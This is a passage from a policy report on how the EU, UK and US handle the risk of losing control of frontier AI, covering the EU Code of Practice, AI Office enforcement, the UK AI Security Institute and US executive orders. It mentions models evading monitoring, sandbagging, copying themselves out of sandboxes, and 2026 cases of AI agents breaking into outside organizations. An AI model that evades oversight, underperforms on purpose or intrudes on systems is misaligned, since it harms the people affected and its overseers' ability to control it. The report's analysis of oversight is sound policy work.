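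Stix and colleagues point out that this definition of loss of control does not imply that the loss is irreversible, while the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* involves having no clear way to regain control. Since a temporary loss could count, such as a model ignoring shutdown commands for an afternoon, a developer cannot skip the assessment by arguing that a permanent takeover is far-fetched.

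Next the signatory looks for sources of risk in three places: what the model can do (capabilities), what it tends to do (propensities), and what its surroundings allow it to do (affordances). The capabilities on the Code's list include:

- acting autonomously and planning over long periods
- deceiving people and evading human oversight
- recognizing that it is being tested
- copying or improving itself
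- automating AI research

The propensities listed in the Code include misalignment with human intent or values, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and collusion with other AI systems. The Code turns the concerns ministers raised in Seoul into a list of things to check.

The signatory then analyses each risk, partly by testing the model. Testers must guard against "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on purpose. Independent evaluators must also take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

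The company needs acceptance criteria before it can judge the results. For each of the four subjects, it defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can hide a forbidden side task from monitoring software, and sets the first tier at success in 1 percent of attempts and the second at 10 percent. A new model that succeeds in 3 percent has reached the first tier, so the developer must have the safeguards it planned for that tier in place. The developer must also leave a margin for error, since the tests may understate what the model can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards or hold back the model. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only once the risk is acceptable.

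Some of the Code's safeguards are aimed at the model itself, including ways to keep its written reasoning open to inspection and defences against any attempt by the model to undermine other safeguards. The Code's security section treats models as possible insider threats, much as Shah and colleagues proposed, and calls for companies to run them in sandboxes, closed environments meant to stop them from reaching other systems.

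According to BCLP, another law firm, the company sends its findings before release in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. If a serious incident happens later, the company must send a first report by a deadline that depends on the harm. It has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model secretly copying out its own files. It has ten days for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

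### Is loss of control treated like misuse?

The Code applies the same steps to all four risks, and most entries on its lists of capabilities and propensities are at least as relevant to loss of control as to misuse. In practice, though, the requirements are easier to apply to misuse.

The Code describes the chemical, biological and cyber risks partly by how much a model lowers barriers for malicious people. Testers can measure this by giving one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then comparing their plans. Loss of control has no comparable measure, because it depends on what the model would do on its own in circumstances that testers can't safely create.

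The acceptance criteria add to this difference. Companies must define their tiers by a model's capabilities, and may also include its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. This is reasonable for misuse, but propensities matter just as much as capabilities for loss of control, and a company could write a valid set of tiers without measuring them. It would still have to consider propensities earlier in the process, as possible sources of risk. The drafters may have had little choice, since propensities are hard to measure in models that can tell when they are being tested.

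### Who signed, and what a signature means

The European Commission (2025) keeps a public list of the code's signatories. In August 2025 they included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer was on the list. Meta had refused to sign in July. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

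Meta refused to sign the code of practice, but the law still applies to it. Under Article 55, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised technical standard. Those who don't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which is less convenient. A company could in theory leave loss of control out of its alternative, but it would then have to explain why a risk that its rivals assess, and that recital 110 mentions, is not systemic.

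The Code is not binding, even on companies that sign it. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, refusing information or denying access to a model, and it must consider commitments under the Code when it sets the amount. The Code mainly gives officials a benchmark for the vague requirement to "assess and mitigate".

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order companies to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

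The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their Article 55 duties. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and some about copyright and training data.

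By 11 September, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organizations during tests. At a press briefing that day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their advanced models under control" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considered it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

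In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Virkkunen said, "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control."

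The Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This last question concerns loss of control in particular, because a company that cannot follow what its model is doing will struggle to notice the model evading oversight.

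The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, although several outlets called these exchanges an investigation. On 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the two companies' replies, and Bloomberg reported that probes could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The reports mention no fines, restrictions or recalls under the systemic-risk provisions.

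The AI Office's work depends on a small team. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave that figure for the unit holding the new powers, and in late September the New York Times counted about 40 people in the Office's AI safety unit. The unit can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced. Whistleblowers have a channel of their own. The Swiss-based group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, a proposal described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

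### The trouble with unreleased models

An AI system may escape human control before anyone sells it. The EU AI Act is weakest at this stage because it is built like a product safety law.

Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 requires companies to address risks from a model's "development". The Commission relies on Article 55. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the duties, including those on loss of control, apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

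Both provisions make sense if a company eventually sells the model in Europe, because its duties can then extend back to the training stage. They are harder to apply to a model that is never released outside the company. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), companies can't use the exemption for purely internal processes if a model has systemic risk. But a company that uses a model only in its California offices could still argue that it has put nothing on the EU market.

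Lawyers have not settled whether the AI Office can use its powers on unreleased models. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that doing so "raises complex interpretive questions". The remedies are also a problem, because regulators cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin added that a provider can say it has shut down the offending model and switched to another. He suggested that regulators could instead require limits on a model's internet access until the developer fixes the safety problem.

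The reporting rules have a similar gap. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, damage to property or a disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model escapes its sandbox and engineers catch it before it does harm, the company may have nothing to report, although regulators would learn a lot from the case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about that incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that the company filed no formal report on an earlier incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. Euractiv described this as a failure to follow the reporting rules, but noted that the law is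 not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

While the AI Office prepared to enforce these duties, the EU was loosening other parts of the Act to help its companies compete. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The final version postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). One argument for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

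The dates for the systemic-risk duties and the Commission's powers to enforce them did not change. But the delay affected a more everyday kind of control, because it postponed Article 14, which includes the stop button. The requirement that a bank's staff be able to oversee and halt its credit-scoring software, for example, will apply more than a year later than planned.

By contrast, the same package tightened the rules on misuse by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. In January 2026, the Commission had already opened a formal investigation into the social network X over images of this kind made with its Grok tool, using a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission has gone further with this case than with any about loss of control.

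### Too heavy or too weak?

Other companies shared Meta's view that the rules were a burden. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause key parts of the Act for two years, among them the duties on general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would keep Europe from competing. The Omnibus granted much of what they wanted on high-risk systems but did not pause the duties on frontier models.

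The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter replied to such complaints that the chapter is voluntary and applies only to providers of the most advanced models. That is a fair answer to a small firm that builds an app on someone else's model, but a weaker one to a company like Mistral, which would need much the same paperwork as its far richer competitors. Many of the largest developers had already promised in Seoul to set thresholds, so the additional work for them is probably modest.

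The opposite complaint became louder after the incidents of 2026. In a letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those claims and to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's political family, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). He also complained that the EU had neglected liability for AI. The Commission had announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability law.

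The European Commission says it needs no new powers. When a journalist asked about an appeal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow down AI development, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the powers exist but that the AI Office lacks the political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately.

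Benifei's diagnosis fits released models well but unreleased ones badly. The Commission can test released models, order changes to them and take them off the market. But more staff would not settle whether the Act covers an experiment on an unreleased model in California, which is the question the summer's incidents raised.

### The EU on the five levels

The EU has mentioned loss of control in a recital, in the Code and in recent statements by its commissioners, and has made the AI Office responsible for it. The work has little funding, with about 40 people covering loss of control, weapons, hacking and manipulation.

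On the fourth level, the EU's position is strong but indirect. The binding duty concerns systemic risk, and the Code specifies what that means for loss of control. A company that rejects the Code must still satisfy the Commission that it meets the duty in another way.

The Commission has begun enforcement with one of its mildest measures. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic questions that they must answer truthfully or risk a fine, which is more than any summit text allowed. Whether it goes further depends partly on a decision that von der Leyen and the other commissioners had not yet made in late September. The New York Times reported then that they were weighing tougher regulation against the economic and geopolitical harm it could do if other countries did not follow.

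## Did the UK drop misalignment when it renamed its AI Safety Institute?

The UK's AI Safety Institute kept working on the risk of AI systems escaping human control after the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, as its research since then shows. Some journalists had concluded from the new name that it was no longer concerned about that risk. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, but no British law obliges frontier developers to assess the risk of losing control of a model, which is nearly the reverse of the EU's arrangement. The government has made much less progress on its plan for a law on frontier AI.

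### From taskforce to security institute

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the UK government set up in 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, the month of the Bletchley summit, with Hogarth as chair. Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute aimed to tackle chemical and biological weapons and the risk of humanity losing control of a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, also asked it to study social harms, such as AI that manipulates public opinion or reinforces biases in emergency services.

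Peter Kyle, the Labour government's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after the UK had declined to sign the Paris statement. The government explained the change in three texts. It published a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, on the day of the announcement. On 24 February, Kyle made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), and wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chaired the House of Commons science committee.

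| Subject | Press release | Statement to Parliament | Letter to Onwurah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | The institute's focus | The institute's focus | The institute's focus |
| Bias and free speech | Outside its focus | Not central to its work | Outside its focus |
| Economic growth | In the title and throughout | At the start and the end | Mentioned briefly |
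| Risks from the models themselves | Absent | A warning near the end | A warning near the end |

The warning is nearly identical in the statement and the letter. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, Kyle warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and wrote that "we cannot afford to ignore them". He was clearly describing misalignment and loss of control, though he used neither term. In the statement he added that the institute would be "critical to this mission", which gave it the job of dealing with these risks. He also presented them as future risks, after listing crimes that people were already committing.

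The press release did not mention this subject, although Kyle had raised it in Munich. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* quotes him as telling the conference that losing "oversight and control" of advanced AI systems would be catastrophic. Anyone who read only the press release would have thought the institute was now concerned only with misuse.

The government was also unclear about how much was changing. Its press release announced a "reset", but in the same release Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". He later told Parliament that the new name reflected what the team's priorities had always been. That was true of weapons and cyberattacks but less so of bias, since the institute had invited grant applications on that subject.

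### What critics thought the government had dropped

Meyer, writing for Fortune, concluded that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". This was a reasonable inference from the press release, and Kyle's letter was still ten days away. Meyer also thought the UK was aligning itself with the Trump administration, which is plausible given the timing. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* went further, with the subheading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security", and said the institute would now devote itself to countering AI cyber threats.

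Other critics were more concerned about harms to society. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that the government no longer seemed to see bias and discrimination as a priority. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also objected to the narrower remit, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). Kyle answered that other parts of his department would deal with bias, partly through a scheme to fund technical remedies.

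Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research group, had a different objection. The renamed institute was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory while AI companies were offering their frontier models for military use. Khlaaf warned that officials might scrutinize these models superficially "under the banner of security" and approve them before they were ready. These models can have security flaws, and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships".

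### What the institute did next

The institute published a research agenda in May 2025, three months after the change of name. In the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, its staff list six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, which includes chemical and biological dangers
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence, such as manipulation and deception

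The fourth area contains most of the work on loss of control. The Autonomous Systems team studies whether models can get around the measures meant to control them, and whether they tend to take "severely misaligned actions", such as trying to escape human control permanently. The team breaks a dangerous ability down into smaller skills and builds tasks for each, often with simulated websites and networks. By the time of the agenda, it had 50 tasks on the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet.

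Work on crime was less advanced, even though it had been the main new area in February. The criminal misuse team asked models for technical help with various crimes, graded whether the answers were useful, and told developers where their models should have refused. So far it had tested only single text questions. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* described the problem as urgent, but in July the institute was still advertising for someone to lead the work.

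Other researchers at the institute were looking for remedies. Soon after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* warned that this gap was "growing fast" and listed developers losing control of highly intelligent systems among the risks. The industry association techUK (2025) noted that the institute's control team had published work on limiting the harm a misaligned system could do. A separate alignment team tries to make systems behave as intended.

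The AI Security Institute's alignment team wrote in *UK AISI's Alignment Team* that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI," or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of thinking. The team starts with a rough safety case, an argument from evidence that a given system is safe. If the argument relies on one AI model checking another's work, for example, the researchers look for the points where it fails, such as where the checker could miss a well-hidden error. They then try to turn each into a problem that specialists in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, can work on.

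The institute remained interested in misalignment after it was renamed the AI Security Institute. In June 2026 its website listed alignment, control and autonomy as three separate research areas. Its 2026 findings cover both misuse and misalignment. They include OpenAI models beating its hardest hacking test and a July incident in which a model it was testing attacked a real software project.

Meyer's report that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" was also too sweeping. Two of the six areas in the agenda concern effects on society and on people's beliefs, though the institute did drop bias and free speech.

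Khlaaf's worry is harder to dismiss. The institute works closely with defence and intelligence bodies, and says it cannot publish all its methods and aims because they are sensitive. It also depends on AI companies for access to their models, and some of those companies help fund research it coordinates. These ties leave it far less independent than Khlaaf wanted. They don't show that it has been too lenient with any system, but its secrecy makes that hard for outsiders to judge.

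### The Alignment Project

The institute's largest public commitment on misalignment is the Alignment Project, an international research fund. It started in the summer of 2025 with £15 million, according to the UK government's notice for applicants, *The Alignment Project*. By February 2026 it had over £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

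The £27 million comes from a coalition, so it doesn't measure what the British state alone spends on the problem. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other members include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canadian and Australian public bodies, two British research funders, and several philanthropic groups, such as Schmidt Sciences.

*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so about one in 13 succeeded. The projects draw on mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science. One grant went to "Scientist AI", a project of the research organization LawZero. Two others went to fellows of the Canadian institute Amii for work on making advanced systems more trustworthy (Amii, 2026). Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million,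 and recipients could also get computing time and advice from the AI Security Institute's scientists. The AI Security Institute also has a separate Challenge Fund for subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse, with a limit of £200,000 per project.

The Alignment Project is the best evidence against the claim that the UK dropped misalignment, since the government created it after the renaming and solely to address misalignment. In February 2026 ministers promised a second round of grants that summer. The AI Security Institute later said on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

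### Safety in the service of growth

Much of the ministers' press release on the grants was about the economy. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that trust was "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and that alignment research tackled it directly. Kyle had made a similar case a year earlier through the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's plan for using AI to drive growth, which came out a few weeks before the institute was renamed.

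Kyle told Parliament that the plan would create "one of the biggest clusters of AI innovation in the world" and bring a new era of prosperity, but that none of this was possible without reducing the risks. In its press release on the renaming, the government said the institute would raise public confidence in AI, which would lead more people and businesses to use it, and that the resulting growth would "put more money in people's pockets". In the same press release, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services.

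In this reasoning, work on risk is a means to growth. That is a good argument for testing and research, which help build trust without delaying a company's products. It is a weaker argument for legal duties, which might deter the companies that the plan was meant to attract.

### The bill that never came

Labour's 2024 manifesto had pledged binding rules for the handful of firms developing the most powerful models. After the party won the election, the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's planned laws, referred to this aim. But the accompanying briefing notes listed no AI bill, as the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed out in *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*.

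The expected AI bill would have required companies to give the institute their models for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. It would have addressed misuse and fears that AI could endanger humanity. Ministers kept delaying it in early 2025 because they feared a backlash from the new US administration. One insider said that a bill had been ready before Christmas, while another said there were "no hard proposals". City AM found that after a year in office the government had not published a consultation.

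The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, had no AI bill either, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). But one of the 37 planned bills, the Regulating for Growth Bill, was meant to encourage AI businesses. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* says it would let companies try out products under temporarily relaxed rules.

By the autumn, Andy Burnham was prime minister, Narayan was in the cabinet, and AI agents from US companies had broken into several outside systems. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI. Narayan first responded that the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law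 made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

This argument was weak. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright rules on training in Britain also don't cover a model that a company trains in California and sells to a hospital in Leeds.

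Narayan changed his tone on 12 October, saying in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), "We will legislate wherever necessary." *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), his statement to Parliament the same day, set out the government's measures, and those on cyberattacks were much further along than those on loss of control. Officials had already used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, and would now extend the scheme. They were taking "first steps" towards a plan for responding to AI agents that act beyond their instructions.

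Narayan also said that the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, to deal better with "AI cyber and loss of control risks". One idea was to include the reporting of near misses, which the EU's incident rules largely lack. The accompanying press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), describes loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", which is close to the wording ministers had agreed in Seoul.

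A week later the government proposed an amendment to the bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026) read it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece. On this reading, a developer anywhere in the world could become a "critical supplier" if, for example, a British energy company used its model. The government could then inspect the developer, make it test its models, and penalize it for refusing. Smith complained that Parliament would have little time to examine such broad powers.

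If Smith is right, the amendment would give the UK real authority over frontier developers. But it would cover them through their customers in essential services, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

### The fear of losing access

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. For example, the framework included no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting, no controls on models that companies use internally, and no power to stop a release. The committee praised the institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. If its scientists found that a model could evade monitoring and the developer disagreed, the developer could still release the model.

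Ministers were still unwilling to close the main gaps. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a frontier AI law and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. That duty had been the core of the bill expected in 2024. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. His main fear, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026), was that Britain would regulate and then find that it had "lost access to the frontier models".

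Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials feared the institute might lose its early access to US models if the UK created a new regulator. This largely explains why the UK has so much research but so little law. The institute can study the newest models because companies let it, and ministers don't want to put that access at risk.

This fear has some basis, since the UK has no frontier developer of its own. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 percent in the EU. But the difference between the two figures is small, considering how much more AI law the EU has. It suggests that companies sometimes delay releases in regulated markets but seldom abandon those markets. Compulsory testing before release might deter them more than the EU's current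 rules do, so the figures don't show how they would respond to it.

Voluntary access has also turned out to be uncertain. In October Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks in talks with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to unreleased models for the institute. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, argues that Parliament can set terms for any AI sold in Britain. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, wants testing before release to become the norm. Reynolds's argument is strongest against compulsory testing, which could hold up a launch, and much weaker against incident reporting or whistleblower protection, because neither would cause a delay.

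Reynolds said that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and the government is hoping for international rules. The UK holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to develop a "new global code" on AI. For the code to cover loss of control, he will need more agreement than the hosts of the Paris and New Delhi summits found.

### What the new name changed

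The institute continued to work on loss of control after it was renamed, although the press release announcing the change didn't mention it. When the UK renamed the institute, it also removed bias and free speech from its remit and added ordinary crime.

The UK does well on the first three of the five levels. Ministers have mentioned loss of control to Parliament, most explicitly in October 2026. The institute's remit has included the subject since 2023. The UK also has funding specifically for alignment research, which is unusual.

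The fourth and fifth levels were still empty in early December 2026. A company that refused to let the institute test its next model would not break any British law, and the amendment to the cyber bill will matter only once ministers write the detailed rules. Ministers have been quicker to legislate against misuse. The government has banned using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and in February 2025 it announced plans to outlaw possessing AI tools optimized to produce images of child sexual abuse.

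## What has the US executive branch put first?

Most of the leading frontier developers are in the United States, which is why British ministers fear losing access to American models and why the US president and federal agencies have more direct influence over these companies than any other government. Since January 2025 they have put winning the competition with China first and preventing misuse, especially cyberattacks, second. President Joe Biden's administration required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Donald Trump ended the requirement. His administration has treated misalignment as a subject for research and, since September 2026, as something for companies to police themselves.

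### Biden's reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. In its opening, he warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security. Loss of control appears only later, in a definition that helped determine which companies had to report to the government.

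The order called the models of most concern "dual-use foundation models". These were large, broadly trained models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of how a model could do so:

- making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
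- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation

The last example gave loss of control the same status as two kinds of misuse. It covered only a model's capabilities. Seven months later, ministers in Seoul added a model's tendencies. A model met the definition even if safeguards kept users from its dangerous abilities.

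Biden required companies to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and how the models did in adversarial tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Until NIST wrote guidance on adversarial tests, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, hacking, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication, which matters mainly for loss of control.

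The duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which EU law presumes high-impact capabilities. A cluster that reached the EU threshold in 116 days would need more than three years to reach this one. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

If a developer had found that its new model could copy itself to outside servers in one test out of five, it would have had to report the result and any countermeasures, but it could still have released the model. If it had never run the test, it would have had nothing to report about self-copying until NIST's guidance was ready. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

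Biden's administration also assigned the subject to a government body, the US AI Safety Institute at NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before release. That October, Biden told the institute in a national security memorandum to test at least two frontier models. The tests were to examine whether the models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and whether they could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or automate the development of other models with such abilities. But the institute's first detailed draft guidance for developers was about misuse.

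### From safety institute to standards center

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, ending its reporting duty. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to find and undo agency actions under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days. The new order mentioned neither misuse nor loss of control. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on a later order, described what he had removed as "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

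On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

| Subject | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing |
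| Weapons and cyberattacks | Tests of frontier models | Tests of frontier models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Loss of control | Tests of autonomous malicious behaviour and automated AI development | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Not a main subject | Tests for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" |
| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments |

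Both bodies relied on voluntary agreements with companies, so CAISI lost no power to compel them, but it was now supposed to look for different things. The word "demonstrable" favours misuse, because testers can show that a model writes working attack code more easily than they can show how it would behave outside a test. Covert behaviour remained in the mandate only for adversaries' systems, so CAISI's listed remit would cover a Chinese model's hidden tendency to deceive its operators but not an American model's.

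In practice the staff read their mandate more broadly. In January 2026 they asked for advice on AI agents, including models that pursue misaligned objectives without anyone having tampered with them. They also took up the new work on foreign rivals. In September 2025 they reported that agents built on the most secure model they tested from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them. The finding was useful for security and also supported the case for buying American AI.

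### The AI Action Plan

The plan Trump had ordered, *Winning the Race*, came out on 23 July 2025. It compares AI to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. Its stated goal is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*).

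The plan has three pillars. The first is to accelerate innovation, mainly by removing rules and encouraging adoption. The second is to build infrastructure such as data centers, power supply and chip factories. The third, "international AI diplomacy and security", combines exports of American AI to allies with controls on the chips China can buy. Work on the risks of frontier models is spread across the pillars, and the plan has no separate pillar for safety.

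America's AI Action Plan gives its clearest instructions on misuse. Its third pillar directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, working with developers and with agencies that know about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan also calls for requiring any institution that receives federal research money to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen sequences and customers. It asks for ways to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". So the administration was willing to impose a requirement where it saw a specific danger and could withhold funding.

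Misalignment appears under the first pillar, in an item on "interpretability, control, and robustness". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces a given output. Control here means keeping a system within limits even if it does not behave as intended, and robustness means that it keeps working properly when someone tries to trick it. The drafters acknowledged that experts poorly understand how frontier systems work inside and often cannot explain a particular output. They recommended three steps:

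- a research programme led by the defence research agency DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation
- priority for these subjects in the government's next research strategy
- a hackathon in which academics and others would test AI systems for weaknesses

These are sensible projects, and researchers who worry about loss of control have asked for much the same. But the reason the plan gives is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. A commander cannot rely on a targeting system that fails one time in fifty for reasons nobody can explain. The same research might reveal that a model was deceiving its developers, but the plan does not mention that possibility or ask developers to test for it or report it. The plan also gives no budget for the programme.

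The plan does use the word "alignment" in its instructions for CAISI to study Chinese models, but there the word means agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

### The order of June 2026

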